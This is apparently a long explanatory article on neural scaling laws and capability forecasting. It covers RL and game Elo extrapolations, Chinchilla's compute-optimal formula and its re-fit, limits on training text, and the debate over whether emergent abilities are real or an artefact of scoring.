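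*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) avoids this problem by converting scores into amounts of compute. It defines a system's intrinsic performance as the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach the same score. Suppose that reaching 10 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP and reaching 20 takes at least 1.5 × 10^15 (invented numbers). Intrinsic performance at 20 points is then only 1.5 times that at 10. A badly sized model that uses 3 × 10^15 FLOP to reach 10 points still has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP.

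On this scale the learning curves became regular. After the early part of training, they followed one equation:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other letters are fitted constants. If the model is too small, more experience stops helping, and if there is too little experience, a larger model stops helping. The equation fitted three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task, but the constants varied enormously between them. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits to use compute efficiently, so a law fitted to one task is little help in predicting how much compute another will need.

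A researcher can predict that a run will reach an intrinsic performance of 10^18 FLOP, but can't convert that into a score until someone has trained a model that good. Forecasting scores that no model has reached requires a measure that itself follows a regular trend, and Hilton and colleagues found two. In CoinRun, where the player either gets the coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance. The exponent was 0.40 in the easy version, so ten times the compute would turn one failure per 10 successes into one per 25. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo worked except at the highest levels of skill.

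### The 2026 test at a hundred times the compute

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026) gave single-player games an Elo rating too. The researchers set aside 1,024 game levels and treated each as a contest between two trained programs. The program with more points won, regardless of the margin. A program that moved at random was given a rating of zero.

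They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game with fighting, crafting and a series of dungeon levels, and one RL algorithm, A2C. From runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP they fitted these laws:

StarPilot: Elo = 241 × log₁₀(compute) − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 × log₁₀(compute) − 1,987

Then they trained larger programs to check:

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
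| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Both predictions were about 80 points too high at a hundred times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, an error of about 11 percentage points in expected win rate. A law fitted to average reward extrapolated much worse in StarPilot, and in Craftax it did not fit even the smaller runs. Other laws in the paper predicted the best model size for 10^18 FLOP to within 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax.

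Zheng and colleagues present this as a success, and mostly it is. But in the last step in Craftax, from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, the rating rose by only about 100 points, less than half of the 224 the law predicts. The smaller run had slightly beaten its prediction, which hides some of the slowdown. One step isn't enough to tell whether the curve is bending or the large run was poorly configured, but a forecaster should hesitate before extending that line to a hundred times more compute.

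### Fixed game, fixed method, good scale

These forecasts worked because the researchers kept the game and the training method the same and measured ability on a scale that rose steadily with compute. The slope can differ between games, as it does between Hex and Connect Four. A change of method can shift the whole line, and Go programs have gone through several such changes. Around 2005, they began to judge positions by playing out random games, and improved dramatically. AlphaGo later added neural networks. A forecaster in 2004 with a perfect scaling law for existing programs could still have missed both advances.

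Elo is a good scale, but a program's rating doesn't show what the program can do. The largest Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, against a previous published best of 20.6%, and nobody could have predicted the 54.0% from the Elo law alone.

Even under these conditions, a smooth trend can hide a reversal. In Craftax, the larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the programs first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward. In their account, replacing a skill takes less capacity than adding one, so the smaller model, which got more practice for the same compute, temporarily had the advantage. The researchers left the 10^14 runs out of their Craftax fit for the best training settings. Someone who had only the runs at 10^14 and 3 × 10^14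 FLOP would have wrongly concluded that smaller models were the better choice as compute increased.

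## How does training on unlabelled data produce general ability?

The game programs learned one game at a time, from a reward their designers had chosen. In pretraining, a network learns only to predict the next token of text. It still becomes able to translate, write programs and answer exam questions, although nobody rewards those skills individually. Text covers so many subjects that almost any skill helps to predict some of it.

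### Guessing the last word

Each of these sentences ends in a word that takes a different kind of knowledge to predict:

- "The keys to the cabinet were missing, so Anna went to look for them."
- "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar."
- "The shop had twenty lamps and sold twelve, which left eight."

A model that has learned only which words tend to occur close together might end the first sentence with "it", because "cabinet" is nearer than "keys". To predict "them", it has to learn some grammar. Completing the second sentence requires a fact, and completing the third requires subtraction. A model could memorise the answer "eight", but that wouldn't help with a sentence about a shop that has thirty lamps and sells four. A change to the parameters that improves subtraction in general lowers the loss on all such sentences.

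A language model can't memorise all of its training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Its training text takes up about 5,600 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, which is about 40 times as much. Models do memorise some passages, but they can predict most text well only by learning patterns.

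Although such skills would lower the loss, gradient descent might not find them, because a model can also predict well using shortcuts, such as choosing the number that most often follows "which left". Tests give better evidence that models learn these skills. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Chinchilla got 77.4% right.

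OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has stronger evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-4 exams written for people, such as the bar exam, without specifically training it for them. OpenAI then compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions, so this ability came mainly from pretraining.

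### Prediction as compression

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender can use short codes for tokens to which the model assigns high probability and long codes for tokens to which it assigns low probability. The receiver can decode the message because their model gives the same probabilities. With an efficient code, the length of a token's code in bits equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the token's probability, which is also what the token contributes to the loss. The length of the compressed text is therefore the average loss per token, in bits, times the number of tokens.

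Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla on a collection of web pages and 0.337 on computer code. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so using the model to compress text would shrink the web pages about 12-fold and the code about 24-fold. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which is needed to both compress and decompress the text. They may also overstate the compression, because some of the test text could have been in the training data. Measuring per byte keeps the result from depending on how a tokenizer splits the text.

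A model can use any regularity in a text, whether in spelling, geography or the rules of chess, to encode the text in fewer bits, so one training signal can teach many things. But each saved bit lowers the loss by the same amount, whatever the model learned to save it. A model that gets slightly better at placing commas may reduce its loss more than one that learns to check proofs, because commas are far more common than proofs. This is one reason to expect that benchmark scores can be only weakly tied to pretraining loss, which *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier research.

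### From Hestness to Chinchilla

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponent depended on the task. A better network design reduced the error at every data size but didn't change the exponent.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues extended the idea in 2020. They found power laws relating language models' performance to model size, data and compute, and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built ever larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each saw only about 300 billion tokens.

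Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each. A model that was too small couldn't use the data well, and one that was too large used up the compute before it could be trained on enough text. The best size was between these extremes and grew roughly as the square root of compute, as did the best number of tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger.

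Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so their loss readings for shorter training were taken while the steps were still large. Those readings were too high, which distorted the comparison between model size and data.

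Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOP. The optimal model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's rule and about 2.9 billion under Hoffmann's. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss, which supported the new advice.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their final losses:

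L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. When the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

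For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Ten times the compute, split evenly, pays for about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

Ten times the compute thus lowers the loss by 0.07, or less than 4%. This raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. These gains multiply across tokens, so the larger model assigns a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^31 times higher.

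Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a better idea of how much a small fall in loss improves ability. Both used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Some of that gap may be due to Chinchilla's better optimiser, the program that turns slopes into parameter changes.

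### The re-fit

The formula had a problem. Its constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should see about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the researchers' other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They then fitted the same formula again:

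L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The new constants agree with 20 tokens per parameter and fit the recovered data much better. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their paper had also rounded an exponent of 0.285 to 0.28, a difference that matters when D is in the hundreds of billions.

The two sets of constants give similar results near the original experiments and increasingly different results beyond them. In the table, each increase in compute goes equally to model size and data.

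| Training compute | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Hoffmann's constants predict a loss of 1.78 at a thousand times Chinchilla's compute, which is below the minimum the re-fit gives for any model of this kind.

Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and training data has held up better than the constants in the paper's scaling law. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous, with differences of up to 15%, but the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

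Developers often depart from that ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Using Hoffmann's formula, Harm de Vries calculated in 2023 that a model half the optimal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss. Some developers go much further and train on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. A forecaster who knows only a model's training compute can therefore misjudge its loss.

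### Predicting GPT-4's loss

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss, without using any results from that run. It had trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law relating loss to compute, with a floor on the loss. To make sure that GPT-4 hadn't seen the test text, OpenAI measured the loss on internal computer code that it had kept out of the training data.

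The prediction was very close. GPT-4 falls on the curve in the published chart, although OpenAI gave no numerical error and kept the model's size and compute secret. The extrapolation was by a factor of 10,000, which is a severe test and a hundred times further than the 2026 Google DeepMind test with video games. But OpenAI had advantages that an outside forecaster lacks, since it chose the methods and data for both the small runs and the large one and had built its training system specifically to behave the same way at every scale.

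### Why a power law?

Nobody can fully explain why the loss falls as a power law in model size and data. A good explanation might help forecasters predict when the pattern will stop.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are useful. If the usefulness of each piece falls as a power of its rank, then the loss from the pieces not yet learned also falls as a power of the number learned. The smooth loss curve would then be an average over many small, sudden gains.

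Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look instead at how a network stores information. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. It has to represent far more concepts than that, so the directions overlap and the concepts interfere with one another. When many directions share a space, their squared overlaps are inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, which is the network's width. In a small artificial network, the loss fell at the same rate almost regardless of how common the different concepts were, and four families of open language models also fitted the pattern. If a developer adds layers in step with width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so the loss would fall with the number of parameters with an exponent of about one third, close to Hoffmann's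 0.34.

For data, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked out the exponent from the text itself. Words far apart are less strongly related than neighbouring words, and the strength of the relation falls with the distance n as n^(−β). A small dataset is too noisy to reveal weak relations. The noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tokens, P, so the longest distance at which a model can learn anything grows as P^(1/(2β)). Longer context makes the next word less uncertain, and the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Together these give

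Loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

If β were 1 and γ were 0.3, for example, a hundred times the data would let the model use ten times as much context and would halve the loss above the floor. The formula matched the slopes for small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the researchers adjusted nothing to fit those slopes. But they had to estimate γ from trained models, because nobody can count every possible long context directly. The result also assumes that the model is large enough, so it covers only the data term in Hoffmann's formula.

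An older explanation treats the data as points on a smooth surface that a larger network can map in finer detail. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises a difficulty for this explanation by describing scaling laws in networks that learned random walks on graphs, where the data are sequences of separate symbols with no obvious surface. Several of these mechanisms may operate together, but the explanations have little in common beyond the shape of the curve they predict. None of them yet gives forecasters a reliable value for the floor.

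### Running out of text

Under Hoffmann's formula, a developer can keep lowering the loss by adding parameters and tokens, but the supply of text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the searchable web contains about 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 to 2,100 trillion), based on about 250 billion pages with around 7,000 bytes of text each. The paper assumes that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

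The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years. The paper's median estimate is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, or somewhat earlier if they keep training small models on extra text. The estimate covers only public text written by people. Private text, images and video would add to the stock, though a model may learn less about law or mathematics from a token of video than from a token of prose.

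The shortage is closer in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If Chinese has the same share of tokens, the searchable web holds about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, fewer than a single large training set contained in 2024. Developers can partly make up for this with text in other languages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reviews research that found this for models trained on two languages.

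### Reading the same text again

The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once. Hoffmann's formula can't estimate how much this helps because it treats a repeated token like a new one, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer should train a model with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text. They cite growth of 3% a year in web text and fourfold a year in pretraining compute. When they trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual settings, repeating the text helped at first, but after enough passes the loss on new text began to rise. The models were overfitting, which means learning the particular passages instead of patterns that carry over. Making the models larger eventually hurt as well.

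Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, which continually pulls every parameter towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual level. The loss then fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated floor of 3.43 for that dataset. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the estimated floor to 3.27 even though each model had only 300 million parameters. By averaging larger models, they could match the loss that the usual method would need about five times as much text to reach. Their dataset was 7,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so it is still an extrapolation to expect a fivefold saving at the scale of a leading model.

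*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the scaling law for the overfitting caused by repeating data. Under this law, a developer should at some point stop repeating the data and put the remaining compute into a larger model, which improved results in the paper's tests. Strong weight decay cut the penalty's coefficient by about 70%. A shortage of text therefore makes each further fall in loss require more compute, rather than stopping progress at a fixed date, and the amount of extra compute depends on methods that are still improving.

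### Synthetic text and data quality

Developers can also use a model to generate more training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats this text in the same framework as repeated data. Paraphrases and text from a stronger model count as extra tokens, but each is worth less than a new token of original data. The main limit can then be compute, the original data or the size of the model, depending on the run.

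Errors can build up when models learn from text generated by other models. A January 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto repeatedly trained models on generated text. Within a few generations, the models lost the rare cases in the original data and began to produce nonsense. This result is a reason to avoid training on generated text without checking it or mixing in human writing. In self-play, a program also generates its own data, but the rules of the game determine who won, and ordinary prose has no equivalent check.

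Selecting better training data can lower the loss curve. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which discarding half of an already cleaned web dataset gave the best results. Ben Sorscher and colleagues found evidence in 2022 that careful selection can even make error fall faster than a power law. If a developer switches to a better dataset, later losses will fall below the curve a forecaster fitted to the old one. If the test text also changes, the losses aren't comparable.

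### The unknown floor

Even with unlimited text of constant quality, the fitted curve may mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend at high compute in their data, so very small models gave a different forecast from larger ones. The floor is even harder to estimate, because no one can measure it directly. A fit with a low floor and a slow decline can look almost the same as one with a high floor and a fast decline, as the two sets of Chinchilla constants show. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this kind of problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

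A better formula may reduce the problem without removing it. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one large grid of training runs, the new formula roughly halved the error within the range of the fitted runs, but far outside that range its error was only 6% smaller. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the new formula's error at long range was about a sixth of Hoffmann's. Which small models are trained can therefore matter as much as which formula is used.

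## Why can abilities appear without warning while the error falls smoothly?

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, but loss is an average over many tokens. On some tasks, models have scored close to zero at one size after another until a larger one suddenly did well. This is called emergence, and researchers disagree about how much of it is a real change in the models and how much comes from the way researchers score the tests.

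### Flat, then steep

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called this mixture of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities paradoxical. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes:

| GPT-3 version | Training compute (FLOP) | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | up to 4.8 × 10^21 | under 1% |
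| 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 8% |
| 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10^23 | 80% |

A forecaster who extended the line from the smallest models would have predicted a score near zero for the largest.

Such a jump can have little effect on the average loss because any one task makes up very little of the text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1, meaning that the typical probability of the right token rises from 10% to 90%. The overall loss falls by only 0.00002. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

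*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, scores stay close to zero over several powers of ten of compute, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and about 10^23 FLOP for Google's LaMDA. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent.

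A flat curve can also mislead people about why a model is failing. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when shown one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the usual design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

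### An answer that needs 20 correct tokens

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Tests often count an answer as right only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability

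Exact answers = p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves at every step, but the share of answers that are exactly right stays near zero and then rises steeply. Real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If they cluster in a few answers, more answers are perfect than the formula predicts, and the rise is gentler.

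They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, the jump became a fairly smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Short tests can miss accuracy this low, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

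Many claimed cases of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these cases appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice was right. That share would be weaker evidence that scoring causes the jumps if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. Researchers tested the idea more directly by creating emergence on purpose. Small image-recognition networks got steadily better at reading handwritten digits as they grew, but their scores rose abruptly with size when the researchers gave credit only for reading a whole set of digits correctly.

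### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities, and some jumps are hard to explain by scoring alone. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved while accuracy was still flat, which fits the scoring explanation. But on three tasks where models write out an answer, the jump also appeared under scores that give partial credit.

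Giving partial credit for correct digits can also mislead. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A smooth rise in the number of correct digits may therefore be weak evidence that a model can add.

Some tasks also require a model to have a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing how the task is scored does not remove that threshold. This result proves that real jumps are possible, but not that missing layers caused the jumps in GPT-3.

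Luck in training is another cause. In a 2026 experiment that Berti and colleagues review, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, among other things. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The chance of a run being in the successful group rose smoothly with size. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so their curve can look sudden or gradual depending on which runs happened to succeed. In a related experiment that trained existing language models further, the runs still formed two groups when measured with a continuous score.

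A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo found in 2024 that on some benchmarks, as models grew, their scores at first fell on hard questions and rose on easy ones. The two trends cancelled out until scores on hard questions began to rise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a jump persists when researchers change the scoring, the prompt and the mix of questions.

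Data from many models look smoother. Sun and Wang (2025), also reviewed by Berti and colleagues, analysed two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling many model families would smooth the combined curve even if each family jumped at its own threshold. The evidence best supports the view that scoring methods explain many of the famous jumps, but that some abilities do appear abruptly in individual training runs.

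### When does a task become usable?

Even if every jump came from scoring, forecasters would still have a problem, because people often need the exact answer. A program with one wrong token may not run.

Suppose a model becomes usable for a task when 80% of its answers are exactly right. An answer of 20 tokens then requires a per-token accuracy of 98.9%, and an answer of 200 tokens requires 99.9%. A small error in forecasting per-token accuracy becomes a large error in forecasting what people can use. If a forecaster predicts 99% and the model reaches 97%, the share of exact 20-token answers is 54% rather than the predicted 82%. For 200-token answers, it is 0.2% rather than 13%.

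The same mistake can shift a forecast date by years. If the per-token error halves each time compute grows tenfold (an invented rate), cutting it from 3% to 1% takes about 38 times the compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, reaching that level would take more than two years.

A smooth underlying measure is still useful if someone tracks it on the task in question and knows what level the task requires. The overall pretraining loss provides neither a measurement for that task nor the level it requires. Nobody can track progress on a task they haven't thought of testing, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may not learn that a model has an ability until someone happens to give it the right input.

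### How multiple choice weakens the link

Multiple-choice tests are no easier to forecast, even though a model only has to pick one option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks.

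The calculation starts with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log probability into an ordinary probability keeps the models in the same order, so this step loses no information.

When the test considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the score also depends on the wrong options, and the share of questions where it follows compute closely drops to about 40%. The test then marks the answer right only if the correct option has the highest probability, which further weakens the link between score and compute.

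An invented example shows how a better model can get a worse score. A small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. When these are rescaled to add up to 100%, the correct option has the highest share, 40%, so the model gets the point. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, but it has also learned that one of the wrong options is plausible and gives that one 0.05, leaving the other two at 0.01. The correct option now has 36% and the plausible wrong one has 45%, so the model loses the point.

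Such changes do not average out over a large test, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can lose the model a point without gaining one elsewhere. Even a score that changes smoothly can be hard to predict. The Brier score, a continuous measure of the squared error of the probabilities, made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but here it restored almost none of the lost link with compute. To forecast accuracy, a researcher would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and nobody has shown that this can be done reliably.

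### Loss thresholds and grokking

Researchers can plot scores against pretraining loss instead of size or compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

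On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics word problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the exam questions, the threshold also appeared in the probability of the correct choice, which is a continuous measure. Past the threshold, scores rose gradually.

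Combining a threshold with a scaling law for the loss gives a forecast of the compute at which an ability will appear. But nobody knows where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to that data and tokenizer. OpenAI similarly ties abilities to particular levels of log-perplexity, and those levels also depend on the data.

Models trained on different data can have almost the same error but very different abilities. In another experiment that Berti and colleagues review, Elhady and colleagues gave two copies of Meta's Llama 2 extra training, one on Basque alone and one on Basque with 20% English mixed in. The two ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well. The copy with some English gained eight percentage points on Basque multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved sharply. Without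 English in its extra training, it had lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and this didn't show in its error on Basque text.

Abrupt change can also happen within a single long training run. Alethea Power and colleagues described one such case, called grokking, in 2022. A small network first memorises its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, with its training score already near perfect, it suddenly gets the new ones right too. The standard example is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can store the sums it has seen as separate facts or learn a rule that works for all of them. Researchers who looked inside such networks found that the rule had been forming before the test score rose.

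Large language models rarely memorise all their training data, but Du and colleagues suggest that a model may master one pattern, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest. Li and colleagues (2025) reported something like grokking in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its scores in mathematics, coding and other subjects kept improving long after its training loss had levelled off, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed those gains. The grokking-like change happened at different times for different groups of data.

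### Attempts to predict emergence

Of the main attempts to forecast these abilities, only OpenAI's has succeeded for a model that led the field at the time. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. In the 20-token example, the log of p^20 is 20 times the log of p, so taking logarithms turns a steep rise in exact answers into a gradual curve.

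OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method requires small models to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it cannot cover problems they always fail, where surprises are most likely. OpenAI also acknowledged in its report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

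Repeated sampling can narrow that gap. Shengding Hu and colleagues let a model keep trying a problem until it succeeds, which reveals pass rates far too small for an ordinary test to detect. They tested this only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues instead predict the loss from compute, then the benchmark score from the loss. Their relative errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion.

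Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, to predict the scale at which an ability would emerge. A fine-tuned model shows an ability at a smaller scale than an ordinary model. They measured how far fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence and fitted a curve to estimate where the ability would emerge without it. According to Berti and colleagues, the method worked on benchmarks where researchers had already seen emergence, but only up to about four times the scale of the models used. That could give some warning of the next model in a series. It would not have let a forecaster predict the abilities of the largest GPT-3 from the versions below 6 billion parameters, because the largest used 65 times the compute of the biggest of those.

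Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, asked the narrower question of whether an observer can predict during training when an ability will appear. Howe preregistered the study, publishing the rules and predictions before collecting the data. The ability was induction, or continuing a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts "B" when "A" appears again. To do this, the model first needs a component that links each token to the one before it. Howe's rule raises an alarm when this component reaches a set strength.

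The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, differing only in their random seed. To test for false alarms, it also included 15 models that could not learn induction, 10 because they saw text without repetition and 5 because they had only one layer.

In the first 30 runs, induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the steps before induction remaining, and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear. A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe used half of the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, which contained the true time in all 15 others. With its rule fixed in advance, the alarm also worked in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 out of 10 runs in a new artificial language.

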